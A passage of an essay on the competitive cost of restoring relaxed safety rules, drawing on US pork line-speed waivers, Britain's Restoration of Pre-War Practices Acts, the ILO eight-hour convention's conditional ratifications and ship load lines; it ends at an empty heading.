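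Hayes expected farmers, rather than the slaughter companies, to bear most of the loss. He thought that with less room in the plants, the companies would pay less for hogs and their margins would rise. Small farmers would suffer most, because contracts protected the largest farms. So even a firm that cannot charge its buyers more may be able to avoid the cost of a strict rule by paying its suppliers less.

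This would be much harder for a plant that slowed down alone. If other plants had room, farmers could take their hogs there instead. Economists call this *leakage*, the movement of business from firms under a strict rule to rivals outside it. It also occurs in bank lending. Hayes told Radio Iowa that even after a ruling that bound every plant, displaced hogs would travel a couple of hundred miles to a plant that would take them at a discount.

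The ruling slowed six plants to a limit that their rivals already obeyed, so the plants lost an advantage. His forecast is therefore not an estimate of the penalty for being stricter than one's rivals.

There was little time to test Hayes's forecast. Two weeks after the limit returned, an Iowa farmer said it had not affected him yet, according to Pork Business' *Pork Industry Loses Appeal on Line Speeds*. That is very weak evidence against the forecast, since Hayes expected the trouble to start in the autumn. In November 2021 FSIS announced a trial in which plants could apply to run faster again, and the first waiver took effect in March 2022, when the limit had applied to every plant for only eight months.

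### Slow plants among fast ones

The trial created a better test of the penalty. By August 2022, six pork plants had permission to run at maximum speeds of 1,206 to 1,450 hogs an hour, while their competitors were limited to 1,106. The slower plants were roughly in the position of a firm that restores a rule alone.

FSIS estimated what the extra speed was worth in FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026), a proposal to abolish the limit for all plants in the newer inspection system. Ending the six waivers would cost the industry about $105 million a year in lost savings. The six plants slaughter about 19 per cent of the country's 129 million market hogs, so this is roughly $4.30 for each hog they handle. (FSIS's own figure of $2.03 a hog is the saving from its proposal, spread over every market hog in the country.)

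FSIS calculated that if another 21 plants sped up by 15 per cent, the industry's variable costs in the tenth year would fall by 1.2 per cent, from $44.00 billion to $43.49 billion. The retail price of pork would also fall by about 3 per cent. A plant that stayed at 1,106 hogs an hour might then have to accept lower prices without having lower costs, so a lone strict plant could lose more than the direct cost of the rule.

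These numbers are rough. FSIS produced them to support its own proposal, using a simple model of supply and demand for pork, and asked for comments on the assumptions.

The slower plants were still in business after two years of competing with faster ones. In 2024, the 11 plants in the newer system that had no waiver slaughtered 45.6 per cent of the country's market hogs. They may, however, have earned less than they would have at higher speeds.

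### Do faster lines injure more workers?

The fourth premise, that a firm loses more by being strict than it gains from being safer, depends on the size of this penalty. If slower lines prevent injuries, a plant that slows down recovers some of the cost through lower claims and fewer resignations.

USDA paid outside contractors to study faster lines at plants with waivers, and published the results in January 2025. Faster lines either reduced the risk of muscle and joint disorders or made no difference at five of the six pork plants, and increased it at the sixth. The risk depended more on how many hog parts each worker handled per minute than on line speed, so a plant could speed up without adding to the risk if it also added staff.

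The chicken study found 81 per cent of workers at increased risk, though workers at faster plants did not report pain more often, according to DTN. In the pork plants, the figure was 46 per cent.

According to Safety+Health's *USDA moves to ‘formalize’ faster line speeds in meat-processing plants*, the studies found that speed was not the leading factor in workers' overall risk but added to it in combination with other factors. USDA went further than these findings when it described the research as confirming no direct link between processing speeds and injuries.

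The pork plants were also probably not typical. FSIS admitted only plants that had gone three years without a citation from the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA. Critics quoted in Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* (2026) said the plants were fully staffed, unlike most. If they are right, the studies show that a well-run plant can speed up safely, but not that most plants would.

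The chicken industry also cites its overall injury rate. The National Chicken Council's *NCC submits comments supporting USDA proposal to increase chicken line speeds* (2026) gives a rate of 2.4 recorded cases per 100 full-time workers in 2024, down 90 per cent since 1994. The figure does not separate fast plants from slow ones, and it relies on the kind of employer records that Levine and his colleagues avoided. Levine told Congress that the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

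The finding about staffing suggests that a different rule might protect workers at a lower competitive cost. FSIS expects the 11 pork plants without waivers to hire about four extra workers per line on each shift if they speed up. This would cost the plants $5.3 million a year and save them $229 million. Even if the savings are several times smaller than FSIS estimates, the plants could afford to hire many more workers. A limit on how many parts each worker handles might therefore cost a plant much less than a limit on line speed.

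Neither proposal includes such a limit. The chicken proposal would let every plant in the newer inspection system run at 175 birds a minute. Comments on both proposals closed on 20 April 2026, and by July FSIS was working toward a final rule for poultry, according to the National Chicken Council's *OIRA releases 2026 regulatory plan and unified agenda* (2026). Unions have said they are ready to sue. If FSIS drops the pork proposal, the six waivers end and the old limit applies to everyone again.

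It is unclear who could restore a speed limit to protect workers if the proposals become law. FSIS now argues that it has no authority over the safety of plant workers, and Bloomberg Government reports that OSHA cannot regulate line speeds.

### When the penalty is small

A firm can afford to restore a rule alone if accident savings, insurers, buyers and suppliers together cover the extra cost. The toolmaker's strict rule cost him £30,000 a year, and fewer accidents saved him £10,000. If his insurer also cut his premium by £5,000 and his customers paid 15p more for each of his 100,000 tools, he would break even.

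A stricter rule costs a firm little when the firm would do most of what it requires anyway. Some pork plants would process fewer than 1,106 hogs an hour even without a limit, because their equipment is slow or their coolers are full. The limit costs these plants nothing, so they could promise to keep to it whatever their rivals did. But the promise would not make anyone safer until a plant bought faster equipment or bigger coolers.

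Savings from fewer accidents help a strict firm most when it keeps them. If an insurer bases each firm's premium on that firm's claims, the strict firm receives its savings as a lower premium. If the insurer charges the whole industry the same rate, the strict firm shares its savings with its lax competitors.

Buyers can reward a safer firm only if they can tell which firm is safer. Someone buying a pork chop doesn't know how fast the processing line ran. A supermarket chain could find out by inspecting its suppliers, but it would pay more for safety only if it cared enough about injuries in their plants.

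Distance can also protect a strict firm. Hayes noted that shipping a pig from Michigan to Iowa costs about $10, and that farmers who supply one of the affected plants, in Michigan, have no other plant nearby. If slowing down costs that plant $4.30 a hog, it could pay farmers $4.30 less and most of them would still earn less by sending their pigs to Iowa. The farmers would then bear nearly all of the penalty instead of the plant.

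## Did a law binding every employer restore Britain's suspended workshop rules after 1918?

If firms leave a rule relaxed only because none can afford to restore it alone, a law that binds all of them from the same date should restore it. Britain passed two such laws for the workshop rules that its trade unions suspended in wartime. The Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act 1919 took effect, and most employers seem to have complied. No government brought the Restoration of Pre-War Trade Practices Act 1942 into force.

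### What the unions gave up

Early in 1915, engineering employers and unions agreed to relax some restrictions on making shells and fuses until the war ended. On 17 March ministers met leaders of nearly all the large unions, apart from the miners and railwaymen, and reached a much wider deal called the Treasury Agreement. Under the terms Horne read out in 1919, according to Hansard, the unions would relax their practices if the government made every war contractor promise that any departure from them would last only as long as the war.

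Labour shortages and disappointing output soon undermined this voluntary approach, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Labour, Labour Movements, Trade Unions and Strikes (Great Britain and Ireland)* (2015). In July 1915 Parliament passed the Munitions of War Act, which banned unions from obstructing war production. It also confirmed that the changes were temporary and made employers keep a record of each one.

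The limits on overtime, night work and Sunday work had the most to do with safety, since exhausted workers are more likely to have accidents. The boundaries between trades and the exclusion of women from certain jobs protected skilled men's work and wages. So did rules about who could run which machine, although keeping untrained people off a dangerous machine could also prevent injuries. Limits on output were also partly related to safety because they held down the pace of work, though workers had adopted them largely because employers cut piece rates when output rose.

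Horne found between 30,000 and 40,000 departures from pre-war practice in the employers' records, and he said the list was incomplete. Three-quarters involved women running machines that only men had run before, boys doing men's work, blurred lines between trades, piece rates in place of time rates, or similar changes. At most about 10,000 of the recorded departures can therefore have involved limits on working hours. The Act was mainly about craft rules, so its results are only indirect evidence about safety rules.

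Many union members had doubted they would ever get the practices back. Inskip recalled the Labour politician Philip Snowden warning in 1915 that no power in heaven or on earth could restore them. The unions prepared to fight for restoration, and from September 1916 a joint labour committee published pamphlets on it, including one on the employers' records, as Rubin (1989) notes in *Law as a Bargaining Weapon*, a study of the 1919 Act.

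### The terms of the 1919 Act

After the Armistice the Prime Minister repeated the pledge, and committees of employers and trade unionists spent about seven months negotiating a bill. The employers also wanted to restore the practices they themselves had given up. According to Rubin, the unions asked when anyone had promised the employers that.

Horne told the Commons that leaving restoration to private arrangement risked "a repetition of those controversies which have raged over the last half-century". Clynes would have preferred employers to restore the practices by agreement, but he saw "no escape from this legislative treatment". Both men were concerned with conflict between employers and unions, and neither argued that an employer who restored the rules voluntarily would lose business to one who did not. A law binding every employer would deal with that problem too.

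The bill received royal assent on 15 August 1919, according to Hansard. Horne's account of it, together with the clause printed in Hansard (1919), gives the following procedure:

1. Employers had two months, until mid-October 1919, to restore any practice they had dropped because of the war.
2. They then had to keep it for one year. If they had restored it before the Act passed, the year ran from that August.
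3. A firm founded during the war had to adopt the practices of the most similar pre-war workshops. So did an older firm that had moved into an existing trade during the war.
4. Anyone who wanted to prosecute an employer first had to give a week's notice, naming the practice. If the employer had not recorded the change, the notice also had to identify any agreement that had suspended the practice.
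5. If the employer still refused, the case went to a local munitions tribunal, one of the courts that had enforced wartime labour rules. The penalty was £25 for each day of delay.
6. An employer could defend itself by showing that the worker's union had agreed to give up the practice.

The law covered firms that had made war material, firms that had dropped practices because of the Treasury Agreement, and the government's own factories. It probably covered most of the employers who had relaxed their rules, though not every employer in the country. Industries new to Britain since the war began were exempt.

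Joseph Kenworthy, an MP who supported the bill, thought the fine of £25 a day was too small for big companies. It came to one shilling (a twentieth of a pound) per worker in a works with 500 employees, and little more than a halfpenny in one with 10,000. He also feared that a federation of employers might agree to support any member who risked prosecution. He wanted a fine of at least £100, which the tribunal could reduce for small firms.

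A modest fine could still have worked, because workers could see every day whether their employer had restored a practice, and any of them could bring a case.

The week's notice was a bigger weakness. An employer could wait for a complaint and restore the practice within the week, apparently without paying anything. If nobody complained, the employer could leave the practice suspended and pay nothing. So although the law put every covered employer under the same duty, it left the workers and their union in each workshop to decide which rules were worth enforcing.

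### Competitors at home and abroad

A toolmaker who restored his overtime limits in October 1919 could expect his British rivals to do the same. A competitor founded in 1916 could not undercut him by claiming it had no old rules to restore. Unless the unions exempted some firms, the Act removed most of the competitive disadvantage of restoring the rules within Britain.

The law did nothing about rivals abroad, and Horne's speech shows why they mattered. Britain had sold many of its foreign investments, owed about £1,500 million overseas, and faced new competition from American shipping, so it had to produce more to pay its way. Horne assured the House that the bill would not mean "a reversion to pre-war customs which impeded output".

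But the bill had no exception for such customs, so he was relying on the unions not to insist on them. Seddon and O'Grady, who supported the bill, hoped it would go unused as employers and unions negotiated something better. The government could instead have pursued common standards abroad, such as an international agreement on working hours.

One speaker, the union official and MP James Wignall, gave a reason to think the old rules mattered less to Britain's trade than their critics believed. He had visited American tinplate works some years earlier, and said that a man who coated 30 boxes of plates in eight hours in South Wales coated 80 in the United States with the same type of machine. The Welsh employer ran the machine at about seven revolutions a minute and the American at about 21. Wignall was defending British workers and gave only one example, but a gap of that size would have been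 far larger than the effect of most limits on overtime.

### How far the practices returned

Most of the evidence suggests that employers restored the practices with little resistance. G. D. H. Cole, a socialist writer close to the unions, wrote in 1923 that employers had taken the "line of least resistance" and let the old customs return. Rubin reports that Cole thought the unions' wartime campaign had persuaded employers to do this.

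A history of industry in the Clyde valley, a major centre of engineering and shipbuilding, counted only 25 complaints under the Act. The low number could reflect widespread compliance, or it could mean that unions had traded many of the practices away, because an employer with the union's agreement had a defence.

The cases that reached the tribunals went less smoothly. In Yorkshire, a delegate of the engineers' union brought a case against Smith, Barker & Willson. On 27 February 1920 the appeal judge sent the case back to the local tribunal, which fined the firm £50, the penalty for two days at the rate in Horne's bill. Most employers had to keep the restored practices for a year, and by then more than a third of that year had passed.

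A Scottish appeal ruling troubled the government's own officials. Sir David Shackleton, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Labour, admitted that it "certainly is not in harmony with the promises" that had secured the relaxation of the workshop rules. A union official told the tribunal that workmen could not follow the legal subtleties, and to him it looked as if the government's pledge was being broken.

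It is hard to know how much of the restoration was due to the Act. W. J. Reader, the historian of the Scottish engineering firm Weir's, argued that employers went back to the old ways because they did not want to fight skilled engineers over new mass-production lines. He described this as "a whole industry deliberately putting itself at a disadvantage" against foreign competition. Rubin notes that Cole and another historian, More, saw the matter differently.

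If Reader was right, the employers accepted a disadvantage against foreign competitors because a fight with their own workers would have hurt them more. A strong union can make it expensive for a firm to stay lax and, much like a law, can put the same pressure on every firm in a trade. Before the war, union pressure had upheld the rules without any statute.

Workers could also bring back some practices themselves. In June 1919, before the Act had passed, Remer told the Commons that a large vehicle manufacturer was making 25 wagons a week instead of 50 because its workers were restricting output, though he was repeating an employer's complaint. The Act was probably more useful for restoring rules about who did which job, because workers could slow down without their employer's consent but could not so easily remove other people from their machines.

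### A law to bargain with

Rubin treats the Act as a bargaining weapon. A union could use the threat of prosecution to negotiate. Suppose a shop had started using less skilled workers on a machine during the war, and the change saved the owner £10 a day. The union could give a week's notice and demand the old rule back, or offer to waive the rule in return for higher wages. The owner would gain from any deal that cost less than £10 a day, and the union might prefer the money. Not all unions were attached to the old rules. Rubin quotes a contributor to the debate in 1917 who looked on pre-war conditions with "loathing and disgust" and wanted to barter them for better ones.

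This makes the Act's success difficult to judge by counting restored practices. A union that gave up a rule about boundaries between trades for a pay rise had used the Act successfully, even though the rule never came back. The same freedom is more worrying for safety rules, because workers who are short of money may trade away a limit on overtime, and a tired worker can injure people who had no part in the deal. Inskip wanted unions and the ministry to look for customs that restricted output and could be dropped "without endangering either the health or safety of the workers", but the defence in the Act did not distinguish between customs that protected workers and those that only restricted output.

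The unions' legal advantage was also brief. A firm that restored its practices on time in October 1919 was no longer legally bound to keep them by October 1920. After that, a firm that relaxed its rules again risked a dispute with its union but no fine under the Act. Firms that kept their rules again had to worry about rivals that did not. Rubin traces the background of the 1922 national engineering lockout, in which employers shut out union members, to the disputes of this period. Parliament repealed the Act in 1927.

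### What women and less skilled workers lost

Much of what the skilled men got back meant losses for other workers. Edward Wood, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that 792,000 women had been working in the affected trades in July 1918, and that only 450,000 were directly replacing men. On his figures, the bill threatened the jobs of about 340,000 women who had not taken a man's place. Another MP, speaking for a large women's organisation, warned that women would be "stampeded out of industry".

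Horne replied that the bill only restored pre-war customs for a year and took away no position that women had held before the war. In July an MP tabled an amendment that no woman should be disqualified by her sex from work she could do. According to Hansard, the Speaker doubted that it was in order because it would in effect negate the bill. He ruled out a separate amendment to protect discharged soldiers. The exemption for new industries left some jobs open to women, though one MP feared that employers would use women there to undercut wages.

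Less skilled men also stood to lose. Clynes said that hundreds of thousands of men and women outside the unions that had negotiated the bill had an interest in it, and that labourers should have a right to rise. Yet several leaders of general unions, which represented many of these workers, supported the bill out of loyalty to the skilled unions and because it honoured a promise. They expected to settle any hardship by negotiation.

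Many women would have lost their jobs even without the Act, because the government no longer needed so many shells. A Cabinet paper that Rubin cites recorded workers' resentment at the speed of dismissals from munitions factories in December 1918, eight months before the Act passed. The Act also did not always force women out. A woodworkers' union prosecuted a Glasgow maker of packing boxes for keeping women in jobs that the union said had belonged to men before the war, but the employer won in February 1921.

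These losses help explain why mandated restoration can be controversial even when it solves the competitive problem. People who entered a trade under the relaxed rule may depend on it for their living. The Act treated rules that excluded people because of their sex or training the same way as limits on overtime, which would not have excluded anyone on those grounds.

### The 1942 Act

Unions gave up their practices again in the Second World War, and the government again promised to restore them. Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour, introduced a bill to do so in February 1942, according to *Trade Practices*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. Under the resulting Act, employers would have two months after the end of the "war period" to restore the old practices and would then have to keep them for 18 months, compared with 12 months in 1919. The most important difference from 1919 was that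 the minister would decide when the war period ended.

In December 1946 Bevin's successor, George Isaacs, said he would end it in December 1947 (Hansard, 1946). The following April he said it was essential for the two sides of each industry to agree beforehand on the problems involved (Hansard, 1947). The government then postponed the date to 31 December 1948, as the Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, told the Commons (Hansard, 1948). Employers and unions later agreed to further postponements.

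Each delay also extended the legal war period, so if a firm first abandoned a practice in 1947, that counted as a wartime departure and the firm might have to restore the practice. The Conservative MP Malcolm McCorquodale said the uncertainty made it hard for firms to quote prices for export orders (Hansard, 1950).

Parliament passed another Act in 1950, which limited the duty to practices abandoned by 15 August 1945 and let the government choose any future starting date. Lord Altrincham thought the bill's title misleading and said its real purpose was "to validate the non-restoration of pre-war trade practices" (Hansard, 1950).

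No government ever chose a date, so the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Statute Law Revision Twelfth Report* (1985) concluded that the legislation had never taken effect. The two commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted employers' and union bodies and knew of no objection to repeal. Parliament repealed both Acts with the *Statute Law (Repeals) Act 1986*.

The main reason seems to be that hardly anyone wanted the old practices back. Isaacs told the Commons in 1950 that there was "absolutely no desire or intention on either side" to return to them. Unions had accepted many wartime recruits, so enforcing the old rules would have meant acting against their own members. McCorquodale added that workers had created the restrictions because they feared unemployment, and there was now almost none. In 1919, by contrast, the unions had pressed for restoration, and some of their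 members had already gone on strike against employing women and semi-skilled workers.

Foreign competition may also have played a part. The government cited the country's economic circumstances to justify the delays, and Viscount Samuel told the Lords that American industry was more productive partly because its unions had largely given up such restrictions. But since the unions were not asking for restoration, it is impossible to tell whether this concern would have been enough to prevent it. The examples ministers gave in 1950 were about women and less skilled workers doing skilled men's jobs, so the Act's fate is little evidence about limits on working hours.

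By 1950 the law would no longer have bound every competitor even within Britain, because the new Act exempted firms founded after 15 August 1945. McCorquodale described three firms making the same product, founded before, during and after the war. Only the first two would have to restore the old rules. He expected the exempt firm to follow the others once their industry had negotiated terms. If it had not, the older firms would have been at a competitive disadvantage at home, and every year of delay gave more exempt firms time to enter the market.

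## Why did European states fail to restore the eight-hour day together in the 1920s?

Britain's 1919 Act bound British employers but not their competitors abroad. That year, the Treaty of Versailles created the International Labour Organization (ILO) to deal with such competition. The treaty's labour clauses, which appear in the League of Nations Union's *Provisions relating to Labour contained in the Treaty of Peace*, state that a nation's failure to adopt humane working conditions is an obstacle to others that want to improve theirs.

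The International Labour Organisation's first treaty, the *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention* (1919), limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 hours a week. Delegates adopted it in Washington on 28 November 1919, and it came into force on 13 June 1921. The vote was 82 to 2, according to Hansard (1929), but no country was bound until it ratified the convention.

Most of Europe was already moving to shorter hours. Hansard's *International Labour Conventions* lists 19 European countries that passed eight-hour laws of some kind in the years after the war. In Britain, unions and employers agreed on 48 hours in most trades without a general law. Because so many countries cut hours at about the same time, none fell far behind its rivals. Scott and Spadavecchia's *Did the 48-hour week damage Britain’s industrial competitiveness* examined coal, cotton, and iron and steel, and found no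 significant damage to Britain.

The eight-hour convention was needed mainly to stop countries from going back to longer hours. Germany went back to them in 1923, and the other governments had still not agreed on a common limit by the end of the decade.

### Long hours as a danger to workers

The treaty's labour clauses put limits on working hours alongside protection from sickness and injury. British factory inspectors had some evidence that hours affected health. One report, which an MP read to the Commons in 1926, described a cotton factory that had cut its week by 6½ hours. Its workers became healthier, almost stopped losing time, and produced as much as before (Hansard, 1926). The MP was promoting a 48-hour bill and had picked a favourable case, but the Chief Inspector of Factories had also written in 1921 that output usually returned to its old level after hours were cut.

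German employers argued that workers could not make up for shorter hours by producing more per hour where a machine set the pace. *Postwar Labor Conditions in Germany* (Kuczynski, 1925), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports their claim that output on such machines had fallen in proportion to hours.

In 1919 the German government appointed a commission of mine owners, miners and salaried staff to study a six-hour shift underground. All the members agreed that a shorter shift would be better for miners' health, but they concluded that Germany could introduce a six-hour shift only through an international convention. The miners had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of foreign competition, so their agreement is good evidence that the danger was real, at least for a cut that large.

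### Germany relaxes the limit

The German eight-hour day came out of the revolution of November 1918. Employers feared that the new government would take over their firms, and on 15 November they reached an agreement with the unions that included an eight-hour day at full pay, according to German History in Documents and Images. A government order of 23 November made it law for industrial workers. Kuczynski found that at the end of each year from 1919 to 1922, more than four-fifths of collective agreements set a 48-hour week.

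Hardly anyone in Germany opposed the eight-hour day in its first year. Then the mark recovered, and the price of a dollar fell from 100 marks in February 1920 to 33 in June. German goods became more expensive abroad, and some exporters began asking for longer hours to cut their costs. Employers later complained that Germany had adopted the eight-hour day expecting other countries to follow, and that they had not. The unions replied that other countries had in fact adopted it.

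The employers made little progress in changing the law while the unions were strong. But inflation used up the unions' money, and in 1923 French troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district. The eight-hour orders lapsed on 17 November. On 21 December the government used emergency powers to issue a new decree, which took effect on 1 January 1924.

The decree kept eight hours as the normal working day but allowed many exceptions:

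- A collective agreement or an official permit could extend the day to ten hours.
- An employer could order up to two hours of overtime on 30 days a year without asking anyone's permission.
- An employer whose male workers volunteered for illegal overtime could escape punishment if the overtime was temporary, had a special cause and did them no obvious harm.

The government still treated long hours as a hazard in the most dangerous jobs. Where workers faced unusual heat, poisons, dust or explosives, the working day could be extended by only half an hour, and only if the public interest urgently required it or long experience had shown the extension to be harmless.

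Employers in the chemical industry promptly demanded a ten-hour day. Printers kept the 48-hour week but had to work five more hours at their ordinary rate. When employers and workers could not agree, official arbitrators generally lengthened the hours. The British Prime Minister told the Commons that the Allied commission in the occupied Rhineland could have objected to the decree there but did not (Hansard, 1924).

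Germany tightened its working-time rules slightly with a law of 14 April 1927. The revised text, in the Reichsarbeitsminister's *Bekanntmachung der neuen Fassung der Arbeitszeitverordnung* (1927), made employers pay a supplement, normally 25 per cent, for much of the overtime. This made long hours more expensive but did not restore the eight-hour day of 1918. A weaver who described her working life in German History in Documents and Images' *Eight Hours of Work* (1928) still spent nine hours a day at her loom, six days a week.

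### Promises that waited for other promises

The German decree alarmed other governments. When ministers met in Berne in September 1924 to discuss applying the convention at the same time, each country was waiting for the others, according to the newspaper report *Eight-Hour Day* on Papers Past.

Several governments wrote this waiting into their ratifications. France's lower house first voted to ratify if Germany did the same. Its aim was to give German unions an argument to use against their employers and government, according to a report of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. In early 1927 the French Senate added Britain to the condition. Hansard (1938) lists the four conditional ratifications that remained at that date:

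| Country | Who else had to ratify |
|---|---|
| Austria | Europe's main industrial states in the ILO, and the neighbours with which Austria had economic relations |
| France | Germany and Britain |
| Italy | Germany, Belgium, France, Britain and Switzerland |
| Latvia | Any three of the states of chief industrial importance |

Spain's ratification was also conditional in March 1930, according to Hansard (1930), but by 1938 Spain was on the unconditional list.

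Each of these was a *competitor-contingent commitment*, a promise to meet a safety standard only if rivals meet it too. Some AI companies have made similar promises. Such a promise protects a country from the cost of going first, but some country still has to go first, and here it had to be one whose actions mattered to its rivals. By February 1927, only five European states had ratified unconditionally: Belgium, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Greece and Romania (Hansard, 1927). Belgium was a serious industrial competitor, and its lower house had voted for ratification by 111 to 3, but Belgium's ratification alone was not enough for France or Italy to follow.

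Britain was the most important holdout. France's promise to ratify depended on both Britain and Germany, and in March 1929 the German labour minister said his government was considering a bill to ratify. If Britain had ratified and Germany had followed, France's promise would have taken effect, and Italy would have been waiting only for Switzerland.

An MP asked in 1927 whether Britain would consider a conditional ratification of its own, according to Hansard's *Washington Convention Hours of Work*. But if Britain's ratification took effect only after France's, and France's only after Britain's, neither would ever take effect. The two governments could have avoided this by setting a single date for all the ratifications to take effect.

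It is also hard to know how reliable the conditional promises were. The French labour minister told the Senate that nobody could accuse France of breaking the convention until Britain and Germany had ratified it. A senator added that French employers had stopped opposing ratification because it imposed nothing on them immediately. Their support is therefore weak evidence of how they would have behaved if Britain had ratified.

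### What the ministers agreed in London

The British government invited the labour ministers of Belgium, France, Germany and Italy to London in March 1926. The Prime Minister, Stanley Baldwin, had told the Commons in February that Britain would ratify the convention if the countries could agree on what it meant. He opened the meeting on 15 March, according to the Waikato Times' *Labour Problems* (1926). His Minister of Labour, Sir Arthur Steel-Maitland, warned that doing nothing might lead to "a retrograde movement as a result of international competition".

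Much of the difficulty was in agreeing on what counted as work. One British MP said that English cotton mills counted the time workers spent cleaning machines as working hours, while mills on the Continent added it on top. Two countries could therefore both claim a 48-hour week while one kept its workers in the factory longer. Tom Shaw, a former Labour minister who had chaired the hours commission in Washington, said the ministers settled this by counting the hours for which an employer required workers to be present.

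By 19 March they had agreed on 13 points. The Spectator (1926) thought there was now hope of ratification, and noted that governments could previously have used overtime to get around the convention.

But the ministers had promised only to report their conclusions to their governments. France and Italy wanted to treat the 13 points as interpretations of the existing text. Britain wanted a binding amendment because a later government could interpret the text differently, and countries that had not been in London had not agreed to the points.

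Belgium completed its ratification after the meeting, and Germany published a bill on working hours. Britain did not ratify, and by 1928 was asking the ILO to revise the convention. In March 1929 Steel-Maitland went to Geneva with about 15 points to settle, several of them new. His critics in the Commons said the German and French ministers had offered to attach the London agreement to the convention as a protocol, but he held out for a full revision. Shaw claimed that Britain had stood alone. Steel-Maitland replied that eight of the ten voting governments had backed his resolution, but the workers' delegates voted against it and it did not pass.

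### Why Britain did not ratify

Some British objections were legal. Many British factories worked 47 hours over five days, or 9.4 hours a day. The convention let employers lengthen some days to make up for shorter ones, but only to nine hours. Workers liked the five-day week and did fewer than 48 hours, but government lawyers advised that Britain could not ratify the convention while its own law allowed that schedule. Steel-Maitland said that agreements in engineering and on the railways would also break the convention. Ministers had already raised the railway problem in 1921.

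Britain also distrusted its competitors. Robert Waddington, a Conservative MP from Lancashire, quoted a French politician who said that France's exceptions had produced "a nine-hour day without exceptions". Some French flour millers could work 12 hours a day all year, plus another 260 hours. But Britain had little ground to complain. John Baker, a Labour MP, said its engineering agreement allowed 30 hours of overtime a month, or 360 a year, while critics attacked France for allowing 200.

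Under the treaty's labour clauses, a country that had ratified a convention could bring a complaint against another that had ratified it too, and the procedure could end in economic measures. Waddington's claim that a country had only to report its exceptions to the League of Nations, and faced no penalty for abusing them, was therefore too strong. But a country whose parliament refused to ratify had no further obligation. Not ratifying therefore protected Britain from complaints, though it also left Britain unable to complain about France.

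Employers were partly responsible for the vague wording. According to the Labour MP Morgan Jones, the committee that drafted the convention in Washington had attached schedules defining some of the disputed terms, but delegates removed them at the employers' request.

Even a well-drafted convention would not have held important competitors to 48 hours. The United States did not join the League. The convention allowed a working week of 57 hours in Japan, or 60 in raw silk, and 60 in India, and it exempted China. Waddington blamed Japanese competition for unemployment in Lancashire's cotton mills and thought it absurd to hold the mills to 48 hours on those terms.

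Weak demand for British exports made the government even more cautious. In 1926 Parliament lengthened the working day for coal miners, and men at some pits could now spend eight hours and 50 minutes underground. Percy Harris, a Liberal MP, said that the government had justified the change by pointing to conditions in Poland. Ratifying the convention might have meant reversing that change.

Britain had a competitive reason to ratify the eight-hour convention. About 90 per cent of workers in its main industries already had a normal week of 48 hours or less, so the limit would have cost most employers little, and longer hours in Germany were hurting them. The Balfour Committee, which the government had set up to study industry and trade, concluded that an international standard would help British firms compete, although it wanted the convention revised.

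If Britain had ratified, most British employers would have lost the freedom to lengthen hours later, because a country that ratified could not give notice to leave until 1931. A firm with falling orders could value that freedom even if it had no immediate plans to use it, especially if it expected foreign rivals to find ways around the limit.

### Was foreign competition an excuse?

According to the Office of the Historian, a speaker at the Paris Peace Conference in 1919 said that "the fear or the plea of competition" had often held back reform. He did not say which was more common, but he noted that America paid the highest wages and still competed very well. Governments and employers in the 1920s may have wanted longer hours anyway and used foreign competition as an excuse.

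German hospitals are the best evidence that competition was not the only reason working hours rose. A national agreement in 1920 gave female nurses an eight-hour day, but a decree of February 1924 lengthened their week to 60 hours. No hospital was losing patients to cheaper ones abroad, so the competitive penalty cannot explain the change, though a shortage of money might.

Not all German manufacturers wanted longer hours. Rubber companies preferred the eight-hour day because their workers produced at least as much in eight hours as they had in ten. The strongest opposition to the eight-hour day came from heavy industry, whose leaders, in Kuczynski's view, hoped that longer hours would crush the unions. Competition probably explains why exporters started asking for longer hours in 1920, but the collapse of the unions' finances better explains why employers got them in 1923.

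British employers seem to have been less willing to accept a rule that also bound their rivals. Their representative voted for the convention in Washington, but in 1927 their confederation circulated a case against it. Steel-Maitland, defending himself against the charge of obeying them, admitted that until recently they would have preferred no convention at all. Harris thought many wanted to keep working hours as something to bargain with. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an employer who expected France and Germany to cheat would not have seen the convention as binding on those countries.

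Employers' influence over Conservative ministers cannot fully explain why Britain did not ratify the eight-hour convention. Labour introduced a bill to ratify it in July 1924 but lost office before the Commons could debate the bill. The party returned to government in 1929, again without a majority, after promising to ratify, but Britain still had not done so by 1938.

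## How were safety limits restored in worldwide shipping?

The governments that argued over the eight-hour convention had no right to send inspectors into each other's factories. Ships are easier to check because they have to enter foreign ports to earn money. Under *port state control*, a country inspects foreign ships that enter its ports and can detain them. This lets a government enforce a rule against its own shipowners' foreign rivals, at least while their ships are in its harbours.

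Governments could use this power to enforce two safety limits that they had relaxed in emergencies. In 1941, Britain and the United States relaxed the limit on how deeply owners may load a ship. During COVID-19, port inspectors relaxed the limit on how long seafarers may stay aboard without leave.

### What an extra foot of depth is worth

A load line is a mark on the hull that shows how deep a ship may safely sit in the water. The safe depth depends on the season and the waters, so ships carry several marks, and the strictest is for the North Atlantic in winter, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What is the Plimsoll line?*. Freeboard is the height of the deck above the mark. A ship with little freeboard has little spare buoyancy, and waves reach its deck more easily.

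Owners want to load deeper because it lets a ship carry more cargo. An imaginary steamer 400 feet long and 55 feet wide, whose hull fills four-fifths of that rectangle at the waterline, has a waterline area of 17,600 square feet. If it sits one foot deeper, it displaces another 17,600 cubic feet of water. A ton of seawater takes up about 35 cubic feet, so the ship can carry about 500 more tons. If it normally carries 8,000 tons, that is about 6 per cent more cargo.

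Crew wages and port fees hardly change when a ship is loaded deeper. If the costs of a voyage normally take 90 per cent of the freight income, 6 per cent more freight could raise the profit by as much as 60 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because a deeper ship is slower and burns more fuel. But an owner who went back to the old mark alone could still lose a large part of his profit.

As shipping became more competitive in the nineteenth century, some owners overloaded their ships, and thousands of people died. Lloyd's Register, a society that inspects ships, recommended a loading limit in 1835, but many owners ignored it. Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant and MP, campaigned for a law, and in 1876 Parliament made load lines compulsory. But owners could decide where to paint the lines, and some apparently painted them on the funnel. Parliament did not fix the position of the line until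 the 1890s.

### How British ports changed other countries' ships

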